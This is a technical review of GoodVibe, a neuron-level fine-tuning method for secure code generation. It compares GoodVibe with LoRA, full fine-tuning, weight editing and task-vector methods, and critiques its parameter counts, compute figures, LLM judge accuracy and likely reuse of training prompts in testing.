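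The LoRA baseline was also small, probably with a rank of 2. Thang and colleagues report that it trained 4.9, 5.2, 5.5 and 8.0 million parameters for the four Llama and Qwen models. A rank of 2 on all seven matrices would give 5.0, 5.2, 5.5 and 8.0 million.

For CodeLlama-7B, the figures compare as follows:

| Method | Numbers that training can set | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6,739 million | 6,739 million |
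| LoRA, assuming rank 2 on all seven matrices | 4.9 million | about 6,480 million |
| GoodVibe without clustering | 57.1 million | 57.1 million |
| GoodVibe with clustering | 1.7 million | up to 57.1 million |

Thang and colleagues emphasise the first column, where GoodVibe uses over 4,700 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning, averaged over the six models. Clustering lowers this count by tying weights together, but it doesn't reduce how many weights can change. In CodeLlama-7B, about 0.8% of the weights can change, although the trainable parameter count is only 0.025% of the model's total. The second column is probably more informative about interference with other abilities, though neither column measures how much the weights change.

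### The compute figures

Thang and colleagues also compare how much arithmetic each method needed to train CodeLlama-7B. They report 2.4 PFLOPs for GoodVibe, 4.5 for full fine-tuning and 8.6 for LoRA, where a PFLOP is a million billion arithmetic operations. Surprisingly, LoRA needed almost twice as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning.

In the forward pass, each weight requires two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass requires two more per weight to carry gradients back to earlier layers, and another two to compute the weight's own gradient. Full fine-tuning therefore needs about six operations per weight per token. LoRA freezes the original weights, so it skips the last two and needs about four, plus a little for its added matrices.

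Those matrices add 4.9 million numbers to the original model's 6.7 billion, or about 0.1%. If full fine-tuning took 4.5 PFLOPs, LoRA on the same text should have taken about 3.0. Thang and colleagues attribute LoRA's 8.6 PFLOPs to the extra matrix multiplications, but these are far too small to account for it. Either the LoRA run processed nearly three times as many tokens, perhaps because of padding, or the operations were counted differently.

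GoodVibe should also have taken about 3.0 PFLOPs, because it trains neurons in the first block and gradients must travel back through the whole network, as they do with LoRA. The reported 2.4 PFLOPs is fairly close to that. But by this estimate the two methods should need about the same compute, so it is hard to believe that the claimed saving of more than 70% over LoRA comes from the methods themselves.

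The paper also reports speeds of 1.0 trillion operations per second (TFLOPs) for GoodVibe, 4.4 for full fine-tuning and 6.4 for LoRA. If these are averages over the whole run, dividing the totals by them gives training times of about 40, 17 and 22 minutes. GoodVibe would then have been the slowest of the three, although Thang and colleagues say the savings lead to faster training. They interpret the low speed as lower computational intensity, but it could equally mean that the hardware was idle much of the time.

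The figures cover fine-tuning but not the neuron scoring that GoodVibe has to do first. Scoring takes one pass over 848 programs per language, the same number the model processes in two epochs of training on the secure halves.

The memory saving over full fine-tuning is much easier to believe. AdamW stores two running averages for each parameter it trains. At four bytes each, these averages take about 54 gigabytes for all of CodeLlama-7B and about 14 megabytes for GoodVibe's 1.7 million parameters. LoRA needs about 39 megabytes, so GoodVibe saves only about 25 megabytes over it, which is negligible next to the roughly 13 gigabytes that the model's weights take up at two bytes each.

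### Frozen weights and changed behaviour

Thang and colleagues write that freezing the other parameters "ensures that the model's general capability is preserved". The constraint guarantees something weaker, which is that the other weights keep their values. If a selected neuron's row changes by $u$, then for any input $x$ its output changes by

$$\Delta y = u \cdot x$$

The change in activation is zero only if $u$ and $x$ are at right angles. The neuron from the background section has weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$. One training step changed its row by $u = (-0.02, -0.06, -0.08)$, which lowered its activation on the training input. If a history question produces the input $(4, 0, 1)$, the activation falls from 8.5 to 8.34, although the training example had nothing to do with history. For the input $(3, -1, 0)$, it stays at exactly 7 because the effects of the first two coordinates cancel. With 4,096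 coordinates, the effects are very unlikely to cancel exactly by chance.

Training changes only the selected neurons' weights, but those neurons use their new weights on every token of every prompt, including prompts that don't ask for code.

Training the selected neurons can also change the outputs of neurons that GoodVibe didn't select, because those neurons can receive different inputs even though their weights are frozen. The exceptions are unselected neurons in the input matrices of the first block's attention part, which give the same outputs as before because nothing earlier in the model has changed.

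Normalisation spreads the change further. Before each attention or feed-forward part, these models divide the residual-stream vector by its root mean square, a measure of its overall size. Suppose the vector is $(3, 4, 0, 0)$. Its root mean square is 2.5, so the next layer gets $(1.2, 1.6, 0, 0)$, ignoring a fixed scaling of each coordinate. If an update raises the third coordinate from 0 to 5, the next layer gets about $(0.85, 1.13, 1.41, 0)$. The first two coordinates shrink by almost a third, even though the weights that produce them haven't changed.

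Gradient descent does provide some protection. In its simplest form, each step changes a row by a multiple of the inputs it has just seen, so after many steps

$$u = -\eta \sum_t g_t\, x_t$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_t$ is the output gradient at token $t$. For a new input $x'$, the neuron's output then changes by

$$u \cdot x' = -\eta \sum_t g_t\,(x_t \cdot x')$$

The change depends on how much the new input resembles the inputs from the secure-code examples. A poem may produce vectors that have little in common with those for C++, in which case the neuron's output on the poem will change little. But the vectors for all kinds of text may share a large common part, and then the neuron's output will change for every input. AdamW rescales each coordinate separately, so the formula is only approximate for GoodVibe. The same reasoning applies to full fine-tuning, so this protection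 doesn't come from choosing a few neurons.

The reason for restricting training is presumably that changing fewer weights usually does less damage. That seems reasonable, but each weight may then have to change more to get the same improvement in security.

### Changing what a neuron writes

Targeted Neuron Tuning, the method that Shi and colleagues use for refusal safety, changes a different set of weights. GoodVibe trains a neuron's incoming weights, which determine how strongly it responds to an input. Shi and colleagues train a hidden unit's outgoing weights, its column of the last feed-forward matrix, which determine what the unit adds to the residual stream. If the unit's activation is $h$ and its column changes by $c$, the layer's output changes by

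$$\Delta y = h\,c$$

Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 on a jailbreak prompt and 0.1 on a recipe request. Changing its column by $(0.2, -0.1)$ changes the output by $(0.6, -0.3)$ for the jailbreak and by $(0.02, -0.01)$ for the recipe.

The unit's existing activation therefore determines when the update has an effect. This is an advantage if the unit is active mainly on attacks, but a general-purpose unit would spread the change to other inputs. Training incoming weights can in principle make a neuron respond to a new pattern, and so affect inputs on which it was previously inactive. GoodVibe also selects rows from the last feed-forward matrix, but each row combines signals from all 11,008 hidden units in the block, whereas a column carries the signal of only one.

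Shi and colleagues use no clustering, so every weight in a selected column can change independently. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has the same dimensions as CodeLlama-7B, they train between 256 and 1,024 of the model's 352,256 hidden units. Each unit's column has 4,096 weights, so they train between 1.0 and 4.2 million weights. Their largest setting has more than twice as many trainable parameters as clustered GoodVibe, but changes less than a tenth as many weights.

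Training uses 100 attack prompts with safe answers for each kind of attack. It goes through them 12 times, eight examples per update, for only about 150 updates, and keeps the version with the lowest loss on separate validation examples. Every example pairs an attack with a refusal, so here too the loss has no term for ordinary requests.

They chose the numbers of neurons to match LoRA's parameter counts at ranks 2, 4 and 8. For all four models, the counts fit a LoRA that changes only two attention matrices per block, most likely the query and value matrices, which are a common choice. So the two methods differ in where they train as well as how, since LoRA changes the attention part and Targeted Neuron Tuning changes the feed-forward part. Testing a LoRA with the same number of parameters on the last feed-forward matrix would separate the effect of location from the effect of method.

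### Editing the weights with an equation

A method can also build protection for other abilities directly into the update calculation. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) does this for refusal safety, without gradient training. It targets the gap in safety between languages. Llama-3.2-1B gave unsafe answers to 6 of 313 harmful requests in English but to 179 of the same requests in Bengali.

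They look for feed-forward neurons whose activations differ strongly between harmful and harmless prompts. They then change those neurons' incoming weights so that a harmful request in another language produces activations like those for the same request in English. Everything else stays frozen. The update $\Delta W$ minimises

$$\lVert X_{\text{harm}}\,\Delta W - D \rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert X_{\text{safe}}\,\Delta W \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$$

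Each row of $X_{\text{harm}}$ is the layer's input for a harmful request in the other language, and $D$ is the gap between the neurons' current outputs and the English target. $X_{\text{safe}}$ contains inputs from harmless requests. Liang and colleagues transpose their matrices relative to GoodVibe's, so each column of $\Delta W$ belongs to one neuron.

The first term asks for the desired change on harmful requests, the second penalises any change on harmless ones, and the third keeps the update small. The numbers $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set how much the last two count. Liang and colleagues leave out the nonlinear function that follows the matrix, which turns the problem into ordinary least squares with an exact solution:

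$$\Delta W = \left(X_{\text{harm}}^{\mathsf T} X_{\text{harm}} + \gamma X_{\text{safe}}^{\mathsf T} X_{\text{safe}} + \lambda I\right)^{-1} X_{\text{harm}}^{\mathsf T} D$$

They also limit the rank of the update, using a singular value decomposition to keep only its most important directions.

A single neuron with two inputs can show what the second term does. Suppose the harmful request gives the input $(1, 1)$, the harmless one gives $(1, 0)$, and we want the neuron's output on the harmful request to rise by 1. If $\lambda$ is tiny and we ignore the harmless request, the best update is close to $(0.5, 0.5)$. This achieves the goal but also raises the output on the harmless request by about 0.5. With the second term included, the best update is close to $(0, 1)$, which has the same effect on the harmful request and almost none on the harmless one. Both updates change only this neuron.

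The term can't always separate the two requests. If both produced the input $(1, 1)$, any change to one would apply equally to the other. With $\gamma = 1$, the best update would then produce half the desired change on both.

Liang and colleagues tested the terms on Llama-3.2-1B. The full method reduced the share of unsafe answers across eight languages from 28.3% to 17.5%, according to an automatic classifier, while the score on a multilingual maths test fell only slightly, from 18.58 to 18.36. When they removed the term for harmless requests, unsafe answers stayed at about 17%, but the maths score fell to 11.02. When they instead removed the term they call "Regular", which appears to be the penalty on the size of the update, the maths score fell to 0.11 and unsafe answers rose to 68.6%. Without that penalty, the update can grow very large in directions that the examples barely cover.

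All these edits changed only the selected neurons' weights, which is strong evidence that freezing the rest of a model isn't enough to preserve its abilities. We can't infer from these results how much GoodVibe would damage a model, because Liang and colleagues edited a much smaller model, with a different method and for refusal safety.

Two other experiments suggest that the form of the edit may matter less than these penalties. Raising the maximum rank from 4 to 512 made almost no difference, with unsafe answers staying between 14.9% and 17.5% and maths scores between 17.96 and 18.36. A few directions were evidently enough for this edit, so GoodVibe's one or two shared vectors per matrix may be less restrictive than they appear. When Liang and colleagues instead used neurons chosen by a linear classifier trained to recognise harmful prompts, unsafe answers fell to 14.9%, slightly lower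 than with their own selection, and the maths score was 17.71.

The penalty for harmless requests covers only the kinds of input in $X_{\text{safe}}$. Liang and colleagues took these inputs from a set of reasoning questions, which may partly explain why the maths score held up so well, though the full method still lowered it from 7.75 to 5.27 in Qwen2-0.5B and from 27.53 to 25.13 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. GoodVibe could use a similar penalty by running ordinary text through the model during training and penalising changes in the selected neurons' outputs. This would need extra computation, and someone would still have to choose the text.

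## Tests of the code that tuned models write

To see whether training a few neurons makes a model's code safer, Thang and colleagues gave each trained model programming requests from the CyberNative dataset. A second model, the judge, labelled every answer as safe or unsafe. Their main measure of code security is the safe response rate, the share of answers that the judge labels safe. They also scored the original models and versions trained by full fine-tuning and LoRA. The results for C++, in percent, were:

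| Model (C++) | Original | GoodVibe | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 6.1 | 86.6 | 52.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.0 | 85.9 | 93.4 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.4 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.3 | 90.3 | 89.2 | 95.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 23.6 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 97.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.3 | 87.7 | 96.9 | 99.1 |
| Average in the paper | 35.1 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 86.3 |
| Average recalculated | 32.8 | 87.6 | 86.1 | 84.7 |

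The results for Java were:

| Model (Java) | Original | GoodVibe | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 50.9 | 71.7 | 63.7 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.6 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.9 | 80.4 | 86.8 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.1 | 86.8 | 82.8 | 89.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.9 | 91.0 | 71.5 | 94.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 54.0 | 61.3 | 71.7 | 99.3 |
| Average in the paper | 59.3 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 83.0 |
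| Average recalculated | 57.2 | 77.6 | 75.2 | 85.5 |

The paper's averages don't match its individual scores, so the last row of each table gives recalculated averages. These differ from the paper's by at most about 2.5 points, which doesn't change the overall pattern, but some of the gaps between methods are smaller than that. By the paper's averages, GoodVibe raises the C++ score from 35.1% to 87.5%, the 2.5-fold improvement reported in the abstract. The Java score rises much less, from 59.3% to 76.0%.

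The gain depended heavily on a model's starting score. CodeLlama-7B went from 6.1% to 86.6% on C++, while Gemma-3-12B went from 86.3% to only 87.7%. After training, all six models scored between 85.1% and 90.3% on C++, so their starting scores had little influence on their final ones. The Java scores stayed further apart, and Gemma-3-12B gained only 7.3 points on Java, although it started much lower than on C++.

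### GoodVibe against full fine-tuning and LoRA

GoodVibe's lead over LoRA on C++ comes entirely from CodeLlama-7B, where GoodVibe scored 86.6% and LoRA scored 52.6%. On the other five models, LoRA was ahead by an average of 5.0 points. On Java, each method scored higher on three models, and GoodVibe's average was 2.4 points higher.

Full fine-tuning beat GoodVibe on four of the six models for C++ and five of the six for Java. Thang and colleagues first claimed that GoodVibe matches or exceeds full fine-tuning. In an updated abstract, they claim only that GoodVibe is competitive with it, but they kept the stronger claim in the text of the revised paper. The weaker claim fits the results better, though it is still too strong for Gemma-3-12B on Java, where full fine-tuning reached 99.3% and GoodVibe 61.3%.

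The comparison may also favour GoodVibe because Thang and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data for all three methods. They tried one, two and three passes with GoodVibe on C++, found that two gave by far the best average, and then used two for the other methods. Full fine-tuning also usually needs a lower learning rate than methods that train few parameters. Poor settings could explain why the other two methods did so badly on CodeLlama-7B. Choosing settings separately for each method would make the test fairer.

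The experiment also covered Swift and Go. The original models averaged 27.3% on Swift and 40.1% on Go. GoodVibe raised these averages to 53.6% and 54.0%, compared with 51.9% and 48.9% for LoRA. LoRA did better on three of the six models for Swift and two of the six for Go, although Thang and colleagues write that GoodVibe outperforms it "consistently". Most of GoodVibe's lead on Go comes from the two Qwen3 models. The judge still labelled nearly half of the trained models' Swift and Go code unsafe.

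### Three earlier methods and a simple instruction

Thang and colleagues also scored three earlier ways of training models to write secure code. SafeCoder trains the model on ordinary coding examples and on pairs of secure and vulnerable programs, making the secure programs more probable and the vulnerable ones less probable. Secure-Instruct fine-tunes the model on a large set of programming requests and secure answers produced by language models. HexaCoder trains LoRA matrices on programs that a language model has repaired after a static analyser found flaws in them. At generation time, it also makes the model choose its libraries before writing the rest of the code.

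| Method | C++ average | Java average |
|---|---|---|
| HexaCoder | 97.5% | 83.2% |
| Secure-Instruct | 87.8% | 74.9% |
| SafeCoder | 80.3% | 82.9% |
| GoodVibe (recalculated) | 87.6% | 77.6% |

GoodVibe comes third in both languages. Thang and colleagues suggest that HexaCoder leads partly because it changes the generation step. This is plausible, but a user who wants safer code may not mind the extra step. SafeCoder's C++ average combines scores above 92% on the Llama and Gemma models with scores of only 57.3% on Qwen3-14B and 36.3% on Qwen3-8B, the last of which is slightly worse than the original Qwen3-8B's score. SafeCoder worked so well on four models that its failure on a fifth may just be due to unsuitable settings.

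Telling the model to write secure code takes much less work than tuning it. Thang and colleagues leave this option out of their threat model because people coding quickly won't remember to ask. That is a good reason to want a safer default, but a coding tool's operator can add the instruction to every request automatically, so prompting is still a natural baseline.

Other evidence suggests that a general instruction isn't very reliable. It helped only slightly in Kabanov's repository tasks, and *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* describes its benefits as inconsistent. That paper's method has a language model list the kinds of flaw a request is likely to lead to, then gives that list to the model that writes the code. On CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether code both works and is secure, this raised the average success rate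 from 49.7% to 69.6% without any training. A fair test of GoodVibe would include such specific instructions as well as the general one.

### How accurate the judge is

The judge is Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that Thang and colleagues fine-tuned to answer 1 if a piece of code is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. On labelled C++ and Java code, the fine-tuning reduced its average false positive rate from over 50% to under 16%, while its true positive rate was 95%. Thang and colleagues give no such rates for Swift or Go.

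These error rates are hard to reconcile with the scores. Suppose a "positive" is an unsafe label, so the judge catches 95% of insecure programs and wrongly flags 16% of secure ones. If a share $s$ of a model's programs is really secure, its expected score is

$$0.84\,s + 0.05\,(1 - s)$$

Even a model whose code was always secure would score only 84%. But Gemma-3-12B scored 99.1% on C++ and 99.3% on Java after full fine-tuning, and most of the other trained models exceeded 84% on C++. If "positive" instead means labelled safe, the expected score is $0.95\,s + 0.16\,(1 - s)$, which ranges from 16% to 95%, but the original CodeLlama-7B scored 6.1% on C++. A difference in the judge's accuracy between the two languages could explain some of this, but not scores above 99% in both. So the judge must make errors at different rates on the models' code than on the labelled code.

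One possible reason is that the judge's scores depend partly on style. The trained models learned to imitate CyberNative's secure programs, which may share superficial features such as particular comments, library calls or ways of handling errors. If the judge was trained on similar code, it may treat those features as signs of security. A model that copied them would get high scores even when its code still had flaws.

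Thang and colleagues provide a useful check by repeating the evaluation with two other judges:

| Judge | C++: original | C++: GoodVibe | Java: original | Java: GoodVibe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.78% | 87.58% | 57.23% | 77.58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.10% | 87.50% | 59.30% | 76.00% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.08% | 75.51% | 66.67% | 71.46% |

With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the improvement is 29 points on C++ and 5 on Java, compared with 55 and 20 with the small judge. GPT-5.2 rated the original models' code higher than the small judge did, and GoodVibe's code lower. We would expect this pattern if the small judge were rewarding the style of the training data. We would also expect it if GPT-5.2 made more random mistakes, since those pull every score towards the middle, but a much larger model seems unlikely to be the less accurate judge of security. The improvement on C++ is substantial under both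 judges, but on Java it could be very small.

GPT-5.2 scored only the original models and GoodVibe, so we don't know how LoRA or full fine-tuning would have compared under a stronger judge.

The Qwen 0.6B row exactly matches the averages recalculated from the individual scores, so that row is right and the averages printed in the main results are wrong. The four printed averages should come from the 0.6B judge, but they appear in the 14B row with a zero added to each, which makes the two Qwen rows look swapped. Perhaps the printed averages came from a run with the larger judge, or perhaps someone copied them into the wrong place. Only GPT-5.2's scores clearly provide independent support, because the 14B row provides none if its averages were copied.

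Thang and colleagues defend the judge as "a consistent measurement instrument rather than an absolute oracle". They trained it separately from the models under test, without using those models' output. They also argue that ordinary tools suit this task badly, because static analysers need a whole project, and running the code requires complete programs and suitable inputs, which are impractical to produce at scale.

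A consistent judge helps only if it makes the same kinds of mistake on every model's code. Training changes how a model writes, so the mistakes may change too, and GPT-5.2's smaller gains suggest they do. The claim about running code is also too pessimistic, because *SECODEPLT*, a benchmark with more than 5,900 samples in Python, C/C++ and Java, comes with test cases and working examples of attacks. Using those tests would avoid having to decide which judge to believe.

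### Whether the test prompts were new

Thang and colleagues write that they tested the models on CyberNative prompts held out from training. But they also write that they used all 424 pairs for each language to select and train the neurons. CyberNative has about 423 pairs for each of its 11 programming languages, so no prompts would be left to hold out.

The scores suggest that the judge saw 424 answers in most tests. If a test has 424 answers, its score must be a whole number divided by 424. CodeLlama-7B's 6.1% on C++ fits 26 out of 424, and its 86.6% after training fits 367 out of 424. Thang and colleagues give 72 scores for the original models, full fine-tuning, LoRA and GoodVibe across the four languages, and 67 of them fit in this way. Only about 42% of percentages with one decimal place can come from a test of that size, so we would expect about 30 matches if the real number were unrelated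 to 424.

The tests therefore almost certainly used 424 answers per model and language, the same as the number of training pairs. The simplest explanation is that Thang and colleagues tested the models on the training prompts. They may have done something else, such as sampling several answers to a smaller set of new prompts, but then the matching totals would be quite a coincidence.

If the prompts do overlap, the models had already seen a secure answer to each request twice. They could score well by partly remembering those answers, so we could learn little from the results about requests outside the dataset. The overlap would most distort the comparison with the original models. Full fine-tuning and LoRA would have had the same advantage as GoodVibe, and full fine-tuning can probably memorise more, so the overlap wouldn't necessarily have helped GoodVibe against them. Training on 324 pairs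 and testing on the other 100 would be an easy way to settle the question.

Gemma-3-12B's share of safe C++ programs rose from 86.3% to 87.7%. That is six more safe programs out of 424, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Safe code that doesn't do the job

The judge's instructions cover only whether a piece of code is safe, so the score doesn't depend on whether the code does what the user wanted. A program that does nothing could be rated safe because it has no buffer overflows.

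One of Thang and colleagues' own examples has this problem. The prompt asks for a Go program that copies the user's text into a fixed buffer of size 10 and prints it. GoodVibe's version shortens the text to ten bytes and prints that without creating the buffer, so it doesn't carry out the request. The researchers count this as a fix for a possible buffer overflow, but ordinary Go code can't overflow a buffer the way C++ can. Go's built-in copy function stops when the buffer is full, and writing past the end stops the program instead of overwriting other memory. The change is harmless, but it may not have prevented an attack.

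This problem is common in research on secure code generation. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) report that most studies measure security and correctness on different sets of tasks. When they measured both together, many of the methods they tested did much worse, in some cases cutting the original model's performance by more than half. Some methods made code look secure by deleting the vulnerable lines or by producing code unrelated to the task.

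A small experiment shows how much depends on what we count. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard*, trained models on C programs that they had automatically repaired. They used two methods that leave the original weights alone and train a few added vectors, either before the input (prompt tuning) or in every layer (prefix tuning). They then gave each model 68 requests and checked the code with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser. The results for one model, StarCoder2-7B, work out as follows:

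| Version | Programs that compiled | Compiled with no flaw found | Share of compiled code | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35 | 19 | 54% | 28% |
| Prompt tuning | 30 | 26 | 87% | 38% |
| Prefix tuning | 54 | 43 | 80% | 63% |

Prompt tuning looks best when results are measured as a share of the code that compiled, but prefix tuning is far ahead as a share of all requests, because prompt tuning made the model produce more code that didn't compile. Even the last column overstates how well the methods work, since a program can compile without doing what the user asked.

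Asking a model for secure code can have the same effect. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested StarCoder2-7B by placing a comment about code security before the code to be completed. 82% of the completions were secure by the usual measure, but only 14% were secure and also passed the functional tests.

We don't know whether GoodVibe has this problem. Its other tests cover science questions, maths problems and general knowledge, none of which require writing code. Compiling the 424 C++ programs from each model would be an easy first check.

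### Benchmarks that run the code

Several recent benchmarks run each program, which avoids both the judge and the problem of useless code. They give the model an ordinary request, and the program it writes must pass one set of tests to show that it works and another to show that it resists attack.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding of these tests. It turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks: filling in the missing functions, rewriting whole files, and rebuilding a large part of the project. The instructions describe what the code should do and never mention security. Hidden tests then check the functions and replay a real attack against the running program.

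Six leading models, working as agents that can build and test their own code, produced working programs for 74% to 91% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced programs that were both working and secure for only 25.1% of the tasks, and the others did so for 16.4% to 24.7%. *SecureVibeBench* (2026) found a similar best score, 23.8%, on 105 C and C++ tasks from real projects.

Wu and colleagues are wary of the kind of score that GoodVibe uses, because an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test and language models acting as judges can be fooled. Their security experts found that a program could pass some existing tests for these vulnerabilities just by including the right comments. As a control, they therefore paste the lines of the fix into the vulnerable code as comments and check that the program still fails. The same control would work well on GoodVibe's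 judge. If adding comments from a secure program to an insecure one often changed the label, we would know that the judge's labels depended on how the code looks.

To improve results on such tests, *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen 3.5 35B as a coding agent. One version was trained only on successful secure solutions, which resembles GoodVibe's use of secure programs. On 100 tasks that required adding features to existing projects, the share of working solutions rose from 58.3% to 62.0%, but the share that were both working and secure fell from 13.3% to 9.3%. On tasks that required building web applications from scratch, the share that were both working and secure rose from 18.5% to 27.9%.

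The fall is only about four tasks, so it may be due to chance. Still, copying secure solutions didn't reliably teach the model to write secure code. Wang, Peng and colleagues think the model mostly learned how to make features work. Results improved when they also trained it to plan for security risks and write security tests. With further reinforcement learning, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose by 6.9 points on a separate benchmark, BaxBench.

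Neither study includes a model trained by updating only selected neurons. Wang, Peng and colleagues mention GoodVibe as related work but don't test it. The large agent benchmarks would be a poor test of a model like CodeLlama-7B, which can't work through a repository on its own and would probably fail nearly every task whether or not its code was secure.

Benchmarks of single functions or files are more suitable. *SECODEPLT* covers both of GoodVibe's main languages, and CWEval includes C++ and Go. *Toward Secure Code Generation* introduces a benchmark of 255 tasks with tests that run the code, but all the tasks are in Python, which GoodVibe leaves out. Running the trained models on SECODEPLT and CWEval would give us a much better idea of whether GoodVibe works.

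### Changing weights across the whole model

In *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2026) present SecVecCoder, which takes almost the opposite approach to GoodVibe. They change weights throughout the model and try to isolate the part of the change that concerns security, rather than looking for the right neurons to train.

They train two copies of a model on 803 pairs of programs, one copy to prefer the secure program in each pair and the other to prefer the vulnerable one. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives two lists of changes, $\tau_{\text{sec}}$ and $\tau_{\text{insec}}$, which they call task vectors. The final model is

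$$W = W_{\text{base}} + \tau_{\text{sec}} - 1.5\,\tau_{\text{insec}}$$

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and training moves it to 0.53 in the secure copy and 0.52 in the insecure copy. Both changes are in the same direction, so they probably have more to do with the programs' common style than with security. The formula gives $0.50 + 0.03 - 0.03 = 0.50$, which removes the change. If training had instead moved the weight to 0.48 in the insecure copy, the formula would give $0.50 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.56$, which strengthens the secure copy's change because the two copies changed in opposite directions.

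Wang, Das and colleagues tested six code models with 1.3 to 7 billion weights on CodeGuard+, a benchmark that applies functional tests and CodeQL to the same program. On 17 tasks whose kinds of flaw appeared in the training data, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose for every model. The gains ranged from 2.1 percentage points for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B to 36.0 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which rose from 60.0% to 96.0%. On 12 tasks with other kinds of flaw, the average gain was about 19 points, slightly more than on the first set.

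These are better tests than GoodVibe's, but they are small. Each task contributes 100 programs, but these are likely to be similar because the sampling allowed little variation, so the results depend mostly on 29 tasks. Wang, Das and colleagues also appear to have chosen the factor of 1.5 using the 17 tasks behind their main results, which would somewhat inflate the gains on those tasks but not on the other 12.

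They also scored five earlier methods on the same tasks, but not GoodVibe. A method can score higher on security while producing fewer working programs. On StarCoder2-3B, for example, DeepGuard raised the share of valid programs without detected flaws from 67.9% to 99.2%, but the share of programs that worked fell from 89.4% to 60.0%. The share that were both working and secure fell slightly, from 61.2% to 59.5%.

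SafeCoder was another of the five, so it has been tested both ways. With GoodVibe's judge, it raised the average safe response rate by about 48 points on C++ and 26 on Java. On CodeGuard+, it raised the share of working and secure programs by 3 to 15 points, depending on the model. The two tests used different models, languages and tasks, and the original models did better on CodeGuard+, which left less room for improvement. Even so, GoodVibe's 55-point gain on C++ may not hold in a test that runs the code.

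SecVecCoder also weakens the efficiency argument for GoodVibe. Its training took between 0.7 and 1.8 hours on a single graphics card, even though it involved two copies of the model and changed weights throughout it. The finished model generates code at about the same speed as the original. When training is this short, training fewer parameters saves very little, so a better argument for training only selected neurons would be that it does less damage to the model's other abilities.

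The result most relevant to GoodVibe comes from an early experiment in which Wang, Das and colleagues compared ways of training the two copies. With plain imitation, one copy learned to reproduce the secure programs and the other the vulnerable ones. Between 86% and 96% of the weights that changed moved in the same direction in both copies, so most of what the models learned was how to write programs like those in the dataset, whether secure or not. When the training instead emphasised the tokens that differed between the secure and vulnerable program in each pair, that share fell to between 13% and 52%.

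GoodVibe trains its neurons only to imitate secure programs. Its dataset is different, and it changes far fewer weights, so the same may not be true of its updates. Thang and colleagues could test this by training the same neurons on the insecure half of CyberNative. If the judge's scores then also rose, much of GoodVibe's apparent improvement would have little to do with security.

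## Control experiments on the choice of neurons

GoodVibe's secure examples might improve a model's code whichever neurons GoodVibe trains. Researchers can test this by training other neurons on the same examples. If training randomly chosen neurons improves the code just as much, the scoring stage adds nothing.

### Gradient, activation and random selection

Thang and colleagues ran two comparisons of this kind for code security. In the first, they chose the neurons with the largest activations while the model judged whether code was secure, instead of those with the largest gradients. They kept the number of neurons and the training the same. The safe response rates, in percent, were:

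| Model | C++: untuned | C++: activation | C++: gradient | Java: untuned | Java: activation | Java: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 6.1 | 8.7 | 86.6 | 50.9 | 38.2 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.0 | 17.9 | 85.9 | 48.6 | 49.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.4 | 43.4 | 85.1 | 68.9 | 72.9 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.3 | 59.9 | 90.3 | 65.1 | 69.8 | 86.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 23.6 | 81.6 | 89.9 | 55.9 | 69.6 | 91.0 |
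| Gemma-3-12B | 86.3 | 91.0 | 87.7 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 61.3 |
| Average in the paper | 35.1 | 50.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 76.0 |

Gradient selection is far ahead on average. Thang and colleagues write that it does better for every model in both languages, but activation selection did better for Gemma-3-12B on C++. On Java, the two methods are less than a percentage point apart for that model, a difference of about four programs out of 424.

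The second comparison used random neurons, which did 24.0% worse than gradient-selected neurons on C++ and 14.9% worse on Java. Thang and colleagues report this in a single sentence, without scores for individual models. If the differences are in percentage points, random neurons scored about 63.5% on C++ and 61.1% on Java.

Choosing neurons at random beat choosing them by activation by more than 13 points on C++ and roughly matched it on Java, so activation is a weak baseline. This may be because very active neurons are often active on every kind of text. The large gap between gradient and activation selection therefore makes the gradient method look better than it is.

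The random-neuron control also shows how much of GoodVibe's improvement depends on which neurons are trained. On C++, training raised the average by 52 points with gradient-selected neurons and by 28 points with random ones, so over half of the gain didn't depend on finding the right neurons. On Java, training random neurons gained only about 2 points, compared with 17 for gradient-selected ones. Choosing neurons by gradient clearly helped in both languages, but the C++ result doesn't fit well with the idea that a few special neurons control code security.

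An instruction is another useful control because it changes no neurons. Thang and colleagues put "write code in a secure manner" before each request, which raised the untuned models' average from 35.1% to 51.6% on C++ and from 59.3% to 75.0% on Java. On Java, the instruction alone raised the average almost as much as GoodVibe did. Adding the same instruction to GoodVibe's models raised their Java average to 80.6% but lowered their C++ average to 82.9%.

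### Sensitive neurons learn faster

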